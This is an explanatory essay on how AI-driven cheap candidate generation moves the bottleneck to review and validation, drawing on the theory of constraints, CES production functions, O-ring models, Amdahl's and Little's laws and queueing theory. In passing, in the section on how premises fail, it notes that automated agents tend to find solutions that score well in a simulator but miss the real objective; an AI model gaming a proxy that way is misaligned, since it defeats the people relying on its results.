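# How cheap candidate generation moves the bottleneck to review and validation

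## Candidates, checking and the argument in outline

Many kinds of work involve proposing candidates and then checking whether they are any good. Chemists propose molecules and test them. Programmers propose changes to a program, which their colleagues read before accepting. Mathematicians write proofs, which referees check line by line, and employers sort the applications that job-seekers send in. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made proposing much easier in all of these fields, but it is less clear whether it has done the same for checking. A common argument holds that where it has not, the gains will be smaller than the number of proposals suggests, because work will pile up waiting to be checked. The argument comes from the study of factories, predates AI, and is easy to overstate.

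### A recipe column

A food magazine might print only recipes its staff have tried. A writer drafts the recipes. An editor reads each draft for obvious faults, such as a missing oven temperature, and a cook then makes the dish in the test kitchen. The magazine prints the recipes that come out well. A process like this, in which items pass through one stage after another, is a *pipeline*.

A *candidate* is a proposed item that nobody has yet accepted, in this case a draft recipe. *Generation* is the stage that produces candidates, and *checking* is the stage that decides which of them are good. Checking takes two forms. In *review*, a person or a program inspects the candidate and gives a verdict, as the editor does. In *validation*, the candidate undergoes a trial: the cook makes the dish, a laboratory tests the molecule, a formal proof checker runs through the proof. The two can disagree,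 since a recipe may read well and taste of nothing. (Writers on AI and science often use "verification" or "validation" loosely for the whole of checking.)

The *capacity* of a stage is the most items it can handle per period. *Throughput* is the number of items the whole pipeline finishes per period, and *latency* is the time one item takes from start to finish, including waiting. The *backlog* is the set of candidates waiting to be checked. The *bottleneck* is the stage whose capacity limits the pipeline's throughput.

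Suppose that the writer drafts five recipes a week, that the editor and the cook can get through eight, and, for simplicity, that every recipe passes. Five recipes a week reach print, and the checkers have time for three more that never come. The writer is the bottleneck. Now the writer takes up an AI system and drafts fifty a week, while the kitchen stays as it was. Throughput is the smaller of the two stages' figures:

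throughput = min(candidates generated, checking capacity)

Before the change, output is min(5, 8) = 5 recipes a week, and afterwards it is min(50, 8) = 8. Drafting ten times as many recipes raises output only 1.6 times. The whole gain comes from using the kitchen's idle time, and drafting eight recipes a week would have achieved it. Another tenfold rise in drafting would add nothing, whereas a second editor and a second cook would double output.

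The other 42 drafts each week join the backlog, which holds 420 after ten weeks. Throughput has gone up by 60%, but a draft that now joins the end of the line waits more than a year for its turn (420 ÷ 8 = 52.5 weeks). Real drafts also arrive unevenly, and queueing theory shows that uneven arrivals cause waits even when the kitchen has spare capacity. The magazine could throw the surplus drafts away, which would end the waiting but not increase output.

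The ratio is still 1.6 if some recipes fail, as long as the AI system doesn't change the share of drafts that pass. If half of them fail, for example, the magazine prints 2.5 recipes a week before the change and 4 after it.

### Four premises

In general form the argument runs as follows.

1. Finished output needs both a candidate and a verdict.
2. The new candidates are not so much better than the old ones that they need less checking.
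3. Checking capacity grows more slowly than the flow of candidates.
4. People do the checking and do not skip it.

From these it follows that checking sets throughput and that waiting grows.

The slower growth in checking described in the third premise matters only once candidates arrive faster than they can be checked. A writer who goes from five drafts a week to seven does not move the bottleneck if the checkers can still handle all seven. Faster generation still brings a one-off gain if the checkers had spare time, as in the recipe column, but no gain if they were already busy all week.

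### From the factory to the laboratory

The physicist Eliyahu Goldratt gave the idea its best-known form. In the late 1970s a neighbour who ran a plant that made chicken coops asked him for help with scheduling, and the program Goldratt wrote soon tripled the plant's output. Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner (2007), in *The evolution of a management philosophy*, trace how that program grew into the theory of constraints, whose main tenet is that every system has at least one constraint that limits its performance. Goldratt and Jeff Cox set out the theory in a 1984 novel, *The Goal*. Levinson uses the novel's Boy Scout hike to illustrate that no set of interdependent activities can go faster than its slowest part.

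Goldratt's schedules met resistance because they deliberately left some machines idle. Most American plants judged workers by how busy they were, so workers ignored the schedules and made parts that nobody needed yet. Watson and colleagues explain that running a non-bottleneck machine at full capacity adds inventory without increasing output. Goldratt responded with a list of rules, including that an hour saved at a non-bottleneck is "just a mirage". Like those workers, the writer with fifty drafts has added to the work waiting at the bottleneck without increasing output.

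His remedy has five steps, which apply fairly well to the magazine. The first is to find the constraint, which is now the test kitchen. The second is to get the most out of it, for instance by never letting the cook spend an afternoon on a draft that the editor could have rejected in a minute. The third is to hold the other stages to its pace, so the writer stops at about eight drafts. The fourth, taken only after these, is to add capacity. The fifth is to start again, because the constraint will have moved. ACCA, the accountancy body, adds in its teaching notes on the theory that the last constraint is likely to be market demand, which for a magazine means a limited number of readers.

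The third step is the hard one to carry over. Goldratt, in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, traces it to Henry Ford, who limited the floor space between one work centre and the next. When the space filled up, the workers feeding it had to stop, and everyone could see where the trouble was. Draft recipes on a disk take up no floor space, and nothing forces their writer to stop. Candidates also differ enormously in value, whereas parts on a production line are meant to be alike. An hour at a factory bottleneck is worth much the same whichever part is in the machine, but most molecules are useless, so the value of an hour of checking depends heavily on which candidates are checked.

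Martin Weitzman developed a related idea in economics. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models an economy in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and every success adds to the stock for the next round. Before long, the number of possible combinations no longer limits growth, which depends instead on how fast people can process potential ideas into usable form. This is a result about a model, and "processing" includes developing sound ideas as well as checking them. But as in the recipe column, candidates end up plentiful and the capacity to process them is scarce.

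The abundance of candidates in Weitzman's model came from the arithmetic of combinations, whereas in the AI version it comes from machines that write hypotheses at almost no cost. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of physical tests to stay the same unless somebody invests heavily in laboratories. Without large changes in how science allocates its resources, they write, automated ideation "will merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". For example, computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but to confirm one, researchers have to run demanding calculations, then make the material and measure it. Similarly, an AI system might design a drought-resistant crop quickly, but the crop would still have to grow in a field for one or more seasons. They use this conditional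 forecast to support a proposal for markets in which AI agents and human scientists would trade and allocate scarce resources such as laboratory time.

### How each premise can fail

Finished output may not always need checking. A list of dinner ideas can help a home cook who will never follow any of them exactly, and a rough hypothesis can help a scientist in the same way. More computing might also substitute for a physical trial, though Tomašev and colleagues mostly doubt that AI systems can avoid physical experiments by mining old records or running simulations. Records show correlations under past conditions, which are not enough to establish causes. Simulations are often crude, and automated agents are good at finding solutions that score well in the simulator but miss the real objective. The researchers would use both records and simulations to filter candidates before the real test.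 How much of the test a good filter can replace surely varies by field.

Evidence on the quality of AI-generated scientific ideas currently favours the premise. *AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 guide to automated research, finds that AI systems are better at producing research-like work than at verifying it. It also cites a comparison in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their promise than human ideas did once researchers carried them out. These findings concern particular systems, however, and could change. If half of the writer's own drafts used to pass and all of the AI system's do, the same eight checks yield eight printable recipes instead of four. Output then rises from 2.5 recipes a week to 8, or 3.2 times as many, with no extra kitchen staff. The cook might also come to trust the drafts and try only one in five.

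The premise about capacity is the one that people argue over most, and Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, gives it a usable form. Filtering holds up only as long as

cost per check × number of candidates ≤ total checking capacity

If the magazine's checkers have 40 hours a week in total and each recipe takes five, they can check eight. To check fifty, they would need 250 hours or a way to check each recipe in 48 minutes. Ma doubts that better AI will close such a gap by itself. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible items, but someone still has to apply a better checker to each one, and checking a complex scientific claim is hard to divide among many workers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model with a similar contrast between a falling cost to automate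 and a cost to verify that depends on human time.

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) considers the objection that much of checking is reasoning, so a machine that makes reasoning easy should make checking easy too. He replies that a limit remains wherever the check needs something reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made. That seems right for crops and crystals, but it doesn't support the premise in fields where the decisive check is itself a computation. Ma's point about applying the checker item by item is also weaker in those fields, because programs can run in parallel.

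In some fields, checking speeds up along with candidate generation. Tomašev and colleagues report that formal languages like Lean, in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, have made validation much easier in theoretical computer science. DeBardeleben's example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest number of points a network can have when there are limits on the links per point and on the number of steps between any two points. A public table lists the largest known network for each of 126 versions of the problem. Its log shows that 192 records were replaced between the start of 2026 and 7 October, across 80 of the versions. DeBardeleben warns that reporting for earlier years is incomplete and that the figures do not prove AI was the cause, but they are what one would expect if candidate generation and exact checking had both sped up.

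The evidence is mixed even in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written after researchers gave it about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs have a Lean version. The others may contain errors, and DeBardeleben thinks formalisation, independent review and correction now limit progress.

The argument also assumes that people do the checking at all. The magazine could print all fifty drafts, which would raise its throughput to fifty a week and leave no backlog, but readers would then be testing the recipes in their own kitchens. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the validation work still outstanding when people carry an AI contribution into a later claim or decision. Skipping the check can be reasonable. If half of the drafts are sound, readers get twenty-five good recipes a week instead of four, along with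 twenty-five bad ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a bad candidate does, which is little for a soup recipe but a great deal for a drug.

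## How much output a cheaper first stage can add

Where people check candidates, the gain from cheap generation depends on how strictly each finished result requires both a candidate and a verdict. Economists call two inputs *complements* when more of one is worth little without more of the other. Generation and checking are usually complements, but the value of extra candidates without extra checking can vary widely by field, and forecasts are sensitive to this value.

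### The smallest-capacity rule

The formula for the recipe column extends to any number of stages. If every item must pass through all of them, and extra work at one stage never saves work at another, a pipeline whose stages have capacities c₁ to cₙ follows the smallest-capacity rule:

throughput = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

When the stage with the least capacity limits the output of the whole process, economists call the relationship a Leontief production function. If the first stage was the bottleneck, making it cheaper raises throughput only to the next-smallest capacity among the stages.

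Suppose the food magazine's cook can test eight recipes a week and its editor can read thirty. Once drafts are unlimited, a second cook raises weekly output from eight to sixteen, and a third raises it to twenty-four. A fourth adds only six because the editor has become the bottleneck.

### When extra candidates save some checking

The rule is slightly too strict for most real work. With more drafts to choose from, the editor can pass over a stew that takes all afternoon and send the cook two salads instead, so extra candidates save a little checking time. Economists describe such in-between cases with the *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* (CES) production function. For two stages it is

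Y = [α·G^ρ + (1 − α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is finished output, G is the number of candidates and C is the amount of checking, each measured relative to its starting level, so all three start at one. The weight α, between zero and one, sets how much output depends on candidates at the start. If α is 0.5, 1% more candidates initially adds about 0.5% to output. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and ρ is a convenient way of writing σ. As σ falls toward zero, the function approaches the smallest-capacity rule. When σ is above one, enough candidates can replace checking altogether.

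Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model software production with this function, and their data on developers are consistent with an elasticity of 0.25. That makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, and with checking still at one, output is

Y = [½·G⁻³ + ½]^(−1/3)

Doubling the candidates changes the bracket from 1 to ½ × ⅛ + ½ = 0.5625, and output rises from 1 to 1.21. Ten times the original number of candidates lowers the bracket to 0.5005 and raises output to 1.26. With unlimited candidates, the bracket is ½ and output still rounds to 1.26, so increases beyond tenfold add almost nothing.

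The ceiling comes from the sign of ρ. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so G^ρ shrinks towards zero as G grows and only the checking term remains:

Y → (1 − α)^(σ/(σ − 1)) · C

Once candidates are plentiful, output is proportional to checking, so doubling the checking doubles output. At the start, doubling the checking alone would have raised output by 21%, the same as doubling the candidates alone.

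The limit on output depends heavily on the elasticity. The table gives output relative to its starting level, assuming equal weights and no extra checking.

| Elasticity (σ) | Twice the candidates | Ten times the candidates | Unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict case) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |
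| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | no limit |

Output has a ceiling at every elasticity below one, but at 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the starting output, too high to matter in practice. An argument that the gains will be small therefore has to show that the elasticity is well below one, not just that generation and checking are complements. This is hard to establish from data. In the column for doubling, the gain from twice the candidates rises only from 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 to 46% at an elasticity of 2. Noisy data could easily confuse the two, even though the first implies a ceiling of double the starting output and the second implies no ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to candidates. At an elasticity of 0.25, raising that weight to 90% (α = 0.9) raises the ceiling from 1.26 to 2.15 times the starting output.

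Most pipelines have more than one check, and each reduces the gain. If doubling the drafts gives the magazine 21% more edited recipes, and the kitchen combines those with the cook's time in the same way, printed recipes rise by only 9%. Demirer and colleagues prove the general result: a gain shrinks at every later layer whose human effort stays fixed. A tool that helps near the end of the process therefore adds more than an equally powerful one at the beginning. Within a layer of their model, AI output counts only if a person reviews it. Usable AI output is min(a, φh), where a is the amount the AI system generates, h is human review effort, and φ is the amount of output one unit of that effort can cover. If φ grows without limit, the layer no longer needs a person.

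Few direct estimates of the elasticity exist. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume 0.3 for tasks across the whole US economy, which with equal weights would put the ceiling at 1.35. They cite studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. One would expect this if computing power were a poor substitute for everything else. It is decent evidence that tasks in general are complements, but it tells us very little about specific pairs such as molecules and assays, or proofs and referees.

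### O-rings and weak links

The idea that one poor step can hold back a whole process has a longer history in development economics, where it helped to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his version after the component whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

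n · B · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where B is output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Because the skills multiply, small lapses add up. Ten tasks at 95% each leave only 60% of the value.

Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that two mediocre workers can't replace a good one within a production chain. But firms can run as many chains as they like, so his theory concerns quality and has no capacity limit. It does limit how much improving one stage can add. If drafting preserves 80% of a recipe's value and testing preserves 90%, the recipe keeps 72%. Perfect drafting would raise this to 90%, so better drafting can increase the value kept by at most a quarter.

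The basic O-ring model fits a space shuttle better than a stream of candidates, because nobody catches the bad O-ring before launch, whereas checking is meant to catch bad candidates while little is lost by discarding them. Kremer covers the second case in a variant where workers act in sequence and can spot defects. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. In this variant, the most skilled people work at the end, because a mistake there ruins something more valuable.

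Charles Jones developed the related theory of weak links in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, which tries to explain why income per person is more than 50 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. He assumes that firms buy many complementary inputs from other firms. A problem at any point in a chain can then reduce output further along, as when a power failure stops a factory that has all the steel it needs. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) applies the idea to research, where computers invert matrices extremely fast but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

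*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the idea of weak links to automation. In its model, output is a CES combination of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and the economy grows steadily. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, but labour still earns about two-thirds of all income because the tasks it still does are essential and scarce.

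The ceiling in these models lasts only while people do the scarce tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as complements to each other, but within any one task a machine can replace a person completely. Similarly, candidates may be a poor substitute for checks even if a machine is an excellent substitute for a human checker. In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the entire economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks.

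### If people move to checking

The 26% ceiling assumes that everyone keeps doing the same job. If machines write the candidates, some of the people who used to do that could check candidates instead.

Suppose a team of ten has five people generating candidates and five checking them, and each person handles one item a week. The team finishes five items a week. A machine then takes over generation and produces as many candidates as the team can check. Output stays at five if the people who did generation are left idle, and doubles to ten if they all switch to checking.

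The general version is just as simple. If a candidate takes g hours to generate and c hours to check, a team with N hours a week used to finish N/(g + c) items and can now finish N/c. Output grows by a factor of

1 + g/c

When the two stages take equal time, output can at most double. If checking took only a fifth of the team's hours, output could grow fivefold, but if it took four-fifths, the gain would be 25% even if everyone could move freely between stages. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law in computing. Moving people to checking therefore raises the limit on output, by an amount that depends on the share of labour that checking originally took.

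Moving people makes an even bigger difference in the CES model. Jones and Tonetti show that when people leave the automated tasks and spread out over the others, labour productivity rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

where β is the share of tasks that machines have taken over. For half the tasks and an elasticity of 0.25, the factor is 2.52. Unlimited candidates on their own raised output by 26%. With twice the checking as well, it rises by 152%. The model of Aghion and colleagues has this movement built in, since it spreads a fixed workforce evenly over whatever tasks remain. Demirer and colleagues hold the human effort at later layers fixed and concede that developers would in practice rearrange their time. If some of the developers in their data did so, part of the gain that the model credits to easy substitution came from extra hours of review, and the true elasticity would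 be even lower than 0.25.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of what happens to the time that automation frees. It uses Kremer's model, in which output is the product of the quality of each task, and assumes one worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed hours on the others and does them better. The economist Alex Imas and a co-author work through the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, assuming that quality rises in proportion to time. Under that assumption, in a job with two tasks, generating and checking, a worker who splits the day evenly does each at quality q, so output is q × q. If a machine then generates at quality θ, the worker can spend the whole day checking, at quality 2q, and output becomes 2θq. This is higher than before whenever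 θ is more than half of q, so output can rise even if the machine is clearly worse at generating than the worker was.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable. They also conclude that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so firms may adopt machines in bundles even if the machines improve gradually. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a firm may hand AI a step that people do better if the steps on either side are already automated. Presumably, firms could drop a human check between two automated steps for the same reason.

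Freed time can therefore relieve the bottleneck, but the O-ring model's assumptions favour this result. The worker is equally productive at every task and already knows how to do all of them. In the model, doubling the time spent on a task also doubles its quality, but a referee who already finds nine errors in ten can't find twice as many by reading for twice as long.

### When people can move

The assumption that people can switch tasks is most plausible within a single job. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who, freed from routine triage, can spend more time on difficult diagnoses. She already has the training and authority for both. Moving between jobs is harder, and Kremer's sequential model suggests why. If the most skilled people already work at the last stage, those freed by automation from earlier stages will tend to be less skilled.

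The gain in output also depends on which part of the work a machine takes over. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how this affects expertise. If the machine takes the routine part, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify for it. If it takes the expert part, more people can do the rest. Checking therefore gets harder to staff in the first case and easier in the second. Generating a proof takes a lot of skill, so mathematicians freed from that work could presumably referee, but someone who drafted standard letters may not be able to tell whether a legal argument in one is sound.

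Training can close some of the gap, but it takes up experienced checkers' time, which is already scarce. In the team of ten, suppose each newcomer to checking takes up a fifth of an experienced checker's week. Output falls from five to four while the newcomers are learning and can't yet check anything. It rises to 6.5 if they later work at half speed but still need the supervision, and reaches ten only when they are fully trained. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, the bottleneck is likewise weaker the faster labour moves.

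A new checker has to understand the candidate before checking it. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans models a cost that arises whenever firms split work between people, because whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what came before. A cook who tests her own recipe knows why she added the vinegar, but if a machine wrote the recipe, she has to work that out first. She may therefore be unable to use all the hours she saves on drafting for extra checks.

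Rules and equipment, as well as skill, can limit how much freed staff help with review. In many countries only a licensed doctor may sign off a diagnosis, so a hospital can't give that work to its freed clerks, however able they are. An organisation may also require that proposals be approved by someone other than the proposer. Rules like these can change faster than skills, at least within a company, but they often exist because a bad approval does more harm than a slow one. If the scarce resource is a microscope or a field of wheat, extra people don't help much, whatever their qualifications.

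Finally, the employer has to want the extra output. Imas and his co-author imagine a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers buy no more than before, the firm keeps one worker and dismisses nine. Likewise, if the team of ten can sell only five items a week, its managers have no reason to retrain anyone. They keep the five checkers, and automation lowers costs instead of raising output.

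## Throughput and latency

Throughput can improve while latency gets worse, so a team may finish more items overall even though each one takes longer. Throughput matters most to the people who run a pipeline, while latency matters to anyone waiting for a particular item, such as a patient hoping for a drug or a customer who has reported a bug. When candidates are easier to generate, each one takes less time to produce, but more of them go to the same checkers, so each can wait longer for review.

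### The time one item takes

Suppose a piece of work takes ten days, three to generate the candidate and seven to check it. If generation became instantaneous, the work would still take seven days, so it would be at most 10/7, or about 1.43, times faster.

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made this argument against the idea that computers could advance only by linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which seemed to need doing in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third, so the overhead alone would hold a machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. His paper contains no equations, but people now write Amdahl's law as

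speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that a stage took and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. With f = 0.3, making generation ten times faster makes the whole 1.37 times faster, and no further improvement in generation can take it past 1.43.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the formula to chip design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the total time, a generator that does this step 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. The 20% is illustrative, but the example shows why a vendor's claim about one part of the work, such as the 50-fold acceleration Synopsys has reported for a selected task, is weak evidence of how soon a chip will be ready.

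When several stages speed up by different amounts, each contributes its share of the original time divided by its own speedup. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives this general form:

speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

In the ten-day example, merely doubling the speed of checking makes the whole 1.54 times faster, which is more than instantaneous generation could achieve.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. In practice they often overlap, and Wang points out that this can save more or less time than the formula predicts. Checking the first half of a design while someone writes the second half saves time without making either job faster. But if the review meeting is on Thursday, finishing a draft on Monday instead of Wednesday saves no time.

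Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI agents, contrasts it with Gustafson's law (from a 1988 paper on parallel computing), under which people may use faster machines to do more work in the same time instead of the same work in less time. If a pipeline uses faster generation to produce more candidates, checking each one could take longer than seven days, because those days probably include a good deal of waiting, and the wait depends on how many other candidates arrive.

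### Items in progress

A simple law connects waiting to the number of items in a system:

items in progress = arrival rate × average time in the system

John Little published a proof of Little's law in 1961. His later survey, *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011), explains that the law holds because an item standing in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. Suppose eight items a day reach a reviewer and each stays for half a day. Over 100 days, 800 items spend a total of 400 item-days there, an average of four items at a time.

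Little's law needs few assumptions. It holds whether arrivals are steady or come in bursts, and whatever order the reviewer works in. It is useful mainly because any two of its quantities give the third. If a software team has a stable backlog of 300 open pull requests and closes ten a day, each pull request stays open for about 30 days on average.

Operations managers usually write Little's law as throughput = work in progress ÷ time in the system. More work in progress can raise throughput until the bottleneck is fully busy, after which it only lengthens the time in the system. Managers can't use the law to identify that point because it doesn't include capacity.

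### Waiting near full capacity

The simplest model that includes capacity is the single-server queue, in which

average time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

For a reviewer who can handle ten items a day, it gives the following long-run averages.

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity used | Time in review | Items in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
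| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | over 100% | keeps growing | grows by 2 a day |

The review itself takes a tenth of a day on average, so nearly all the rest is waiting. The wait rises so steeply because the reviewer has less spare capacity to catch up after a missed day. At eight arrivals a day, a day off leaves eight extra items, and the reviewer can clear two extra a day, so catching up takes four days. At 9.9 arrivals, the reviewer can clear only a tenth of an extra item a day, and catching up takes 99 days. Any run of difficult items has the same effect as a day off.

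The formula assumes that items arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that no item leaves the queue before it is reviewed and that the system has had time to settle. But at 9.9 arrivals a day, a queue that starts short would take roughly a year to reach half its long-run length. An organisation that measures its review times three months after adopting AI could therefore see much less delay than it will eventually have.

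At 12 arrivals a day there is no long-run average, and the backlog keeps growing as it did in the recipe column.

Latency also includes the time it takes to generate an item. Suppose authors used to spend three days on each item and together submitted eight a day. With AI, they spend 0.3 days on each and submit 9.9 a day.

- Before: 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 days per item, and 8 items a day
- After: 0.3 + 10 = 10.3 days per item, and 9.9 items a day

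Throughput rises by 24%, but each item takes almost three times as long. The delay comes entirely from the additional submissions. If submissions had stayed at eight a day, each item would have taken 0.8 days.

A smaller increase in submissions would have improved both throughput and latency. At 9.5 submissions a day, throughput is up 19% and total latency is 2.3 days. Raising submissions from 9.5 to 9.9 a day adds five percentage points to throughput and eight days to latency. In this example, cheap generation therefore increases total latency only when it pushes the reviewer above about 9.7 items a day, which is very close to full capacity.

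The same steepness makes small additions to capacity valuable. Little describes the approach of Mark Harris, who designs staffing systems for a company that runs more than 500 emergency departments. If ten patients arrive an hour and a doctor can treat 2.5, the department needs at least four doctors. Harris suggests 10–20% more staff than the minimum, even though some will sometimes be idle. For the reviewer facing 9.9 items a day, capacity 10% above arrivals would cut the time in review from ten days to one, and 20% would cut it to half a day. But the extra capacity has to go to the bottleneck. Harris finds that additional doctors stand idle in a department short of nurses.

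### What variability adds

An approximation known as Kingman's formula separates the effect of uneven arrivals and review times from that of a high workload:

average wait ≈ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(c_a² + c_s²)/2] × τ

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of capacity used, and τ is the average length of a review. c_a and c_s measure how much the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of reviews vary, respectively. Each is a standard deviation divided by a mean, so perfectly regular arrivals have a c_a of zero. Lecture notes from the Technion identify utilisation and variability as the two drivers of congestion. Because their effects multiply, variability adds the most delay when reviewers are already busy.

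For the reviewer with 9.5 arrivals a day, the first bracket is 19 and τ is 0.1 days. If arrivals and review times were perfectly regular, items would not wait. When both coefficients equal one, as in the single-server formula, the wait is 1.9 days, and the review itself brings the total to two days. If authors submit in bursts, perhaps because they run AI agents overnight and send everything in the next morning, and c_a rises from one to two, the total becomes 4.85 days, although no more items arrive.

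According to AllAboutLean, a manufacturing website, the formula is approximate, works only at fairly high utilisation, and covers a single process whose arrival and service times are independent. Review may well fail the independence condition, since people tend to hurry when a queue is long.

Waits also vary widely around the average. Kingman (1962), in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, proved that when a queue is just short of full capacity, waiting times tend towards an exponential distribution. If the average wait is ten days, half the items wait less than a week, but about one in 20 waits more than a month.

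AI can also make the checkers' own workload more uneven. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that can either do tasks by hand or review AI drafts. A task takes about an hour by hand, while reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error slips through and later requires more than two hours of rework on average. The average human time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but because a few very long tasks hold up everything behind them, tasks wait longer in the queue unless the team was already using more than about 76% of its capacity.

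On these figures, though, AI barely changes total latency. At half capacity, the formula gives an average wait of 0.71 hours with AI and 0.55 without, but the AI-assisted task takes less time once started, so the totals are 1.56 and 1.55 hours. AI is clearly worth having when the team is overloaded. If 1.1 tasks arrive an hour and the team can do only one by hand, the backlog grows without end, but it stabilises if at least 61% of the tasks go through the AI route. This works only because review and rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand, so fast drafting alone would not be enough.

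Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a reviewer who takes delay into account will check less when the queue is long, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their examples, riskier drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the reviewer goes from checking drafts with more than an 11% risk of error to checking only those above 33%. This result is for an ideally rational reviewer in a model, but it suggests that the assumption that people do not skip checks is least reliable when the queue is longest.

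### Steps that more capacity cannot shorten

Adding parallel capacity to a step like review, where items wait for a person or a machine to become free, shortens the queue and raises the limit on throughput. If a second, equally fast reviewer shares the queue, which receives 9.9 items a day, average time in review falls from ten days to about 0.13, and the pair can handle up to 20 items a day.

A *fixed-duration step*, by contrast, takes the same time however much staff or computing is added, because something has to grow, age or show its effects, as in a year of patient follow-up. Little's example is a wine cellar, where bottles age for years without anyone working on them. A cellar that holds 600 bottles for ten years each can release 60 a year. Doubling the racks would raise that to 120 a year, but each bottle would still take ten years.

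Many real checks have limits on both throughput and latency. Suppose an agricultural station has 40 plots and a growing season takes half a year, so it can test 80 crop varieties a year. If AI helps breeders design 200 varieties a year, the backlog grows by 120 every year. More plots would clear the backlog, but each variety's trial would still take at least half a year, or a full year if the rules require two consecutive seasons. The minimum latency is therefore set by the fixed-duration steps that must happen in sequence, however fast everything else becomes. Chip design has a similar constraint, so Wang treats the time needed to make or observe a physical device separately from the time needed to write or approve a design.

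The station can still get its first success sooner by testing more candidates side by side. Suppose each variety has a one-in-ten chance of passing a one-season trial, independently of the others. The station would need ten seasons on average to find a success if it tested one variety at a time, but about 1.5 if it tested ten at a time. Each trial takes just as long, and the station needs ten times as many plots, but a farmer who wants any drought-resistant variety gets one much sooner. Getting a success in less than one season would require a different test, for instance one that uses a measurement available earlier.

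### Limits on work in progress, and priority rules

An organisation that can't add review capacity may cap the number of items in review instead. If 12 items arrive each day, the reviewer finishes ten, and the cap is 20, Little's law puts the time in review at about two days. If the excess items wait on their authors' computers until a place opens up, the recorded review time stays at about two days while total latency keeps growing. The cap reduces total latency only if it leads authors to submit fewer items.

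Wang proposes that hardware-design agents generate fewer proposals when a resource-intensive later stage is busy, much as Ford's limited floor space restricted car parts. If an agent can produce 100 candidates a day and the reviewer can handle ten, the organisation has to admit fewer than one in ten for review, and about one in 12 if it wants the review to take half a day. Wang would let lightweight filters choose which candidates get the resource-intensive check, as long as they never replace a mandatory final check without notice.

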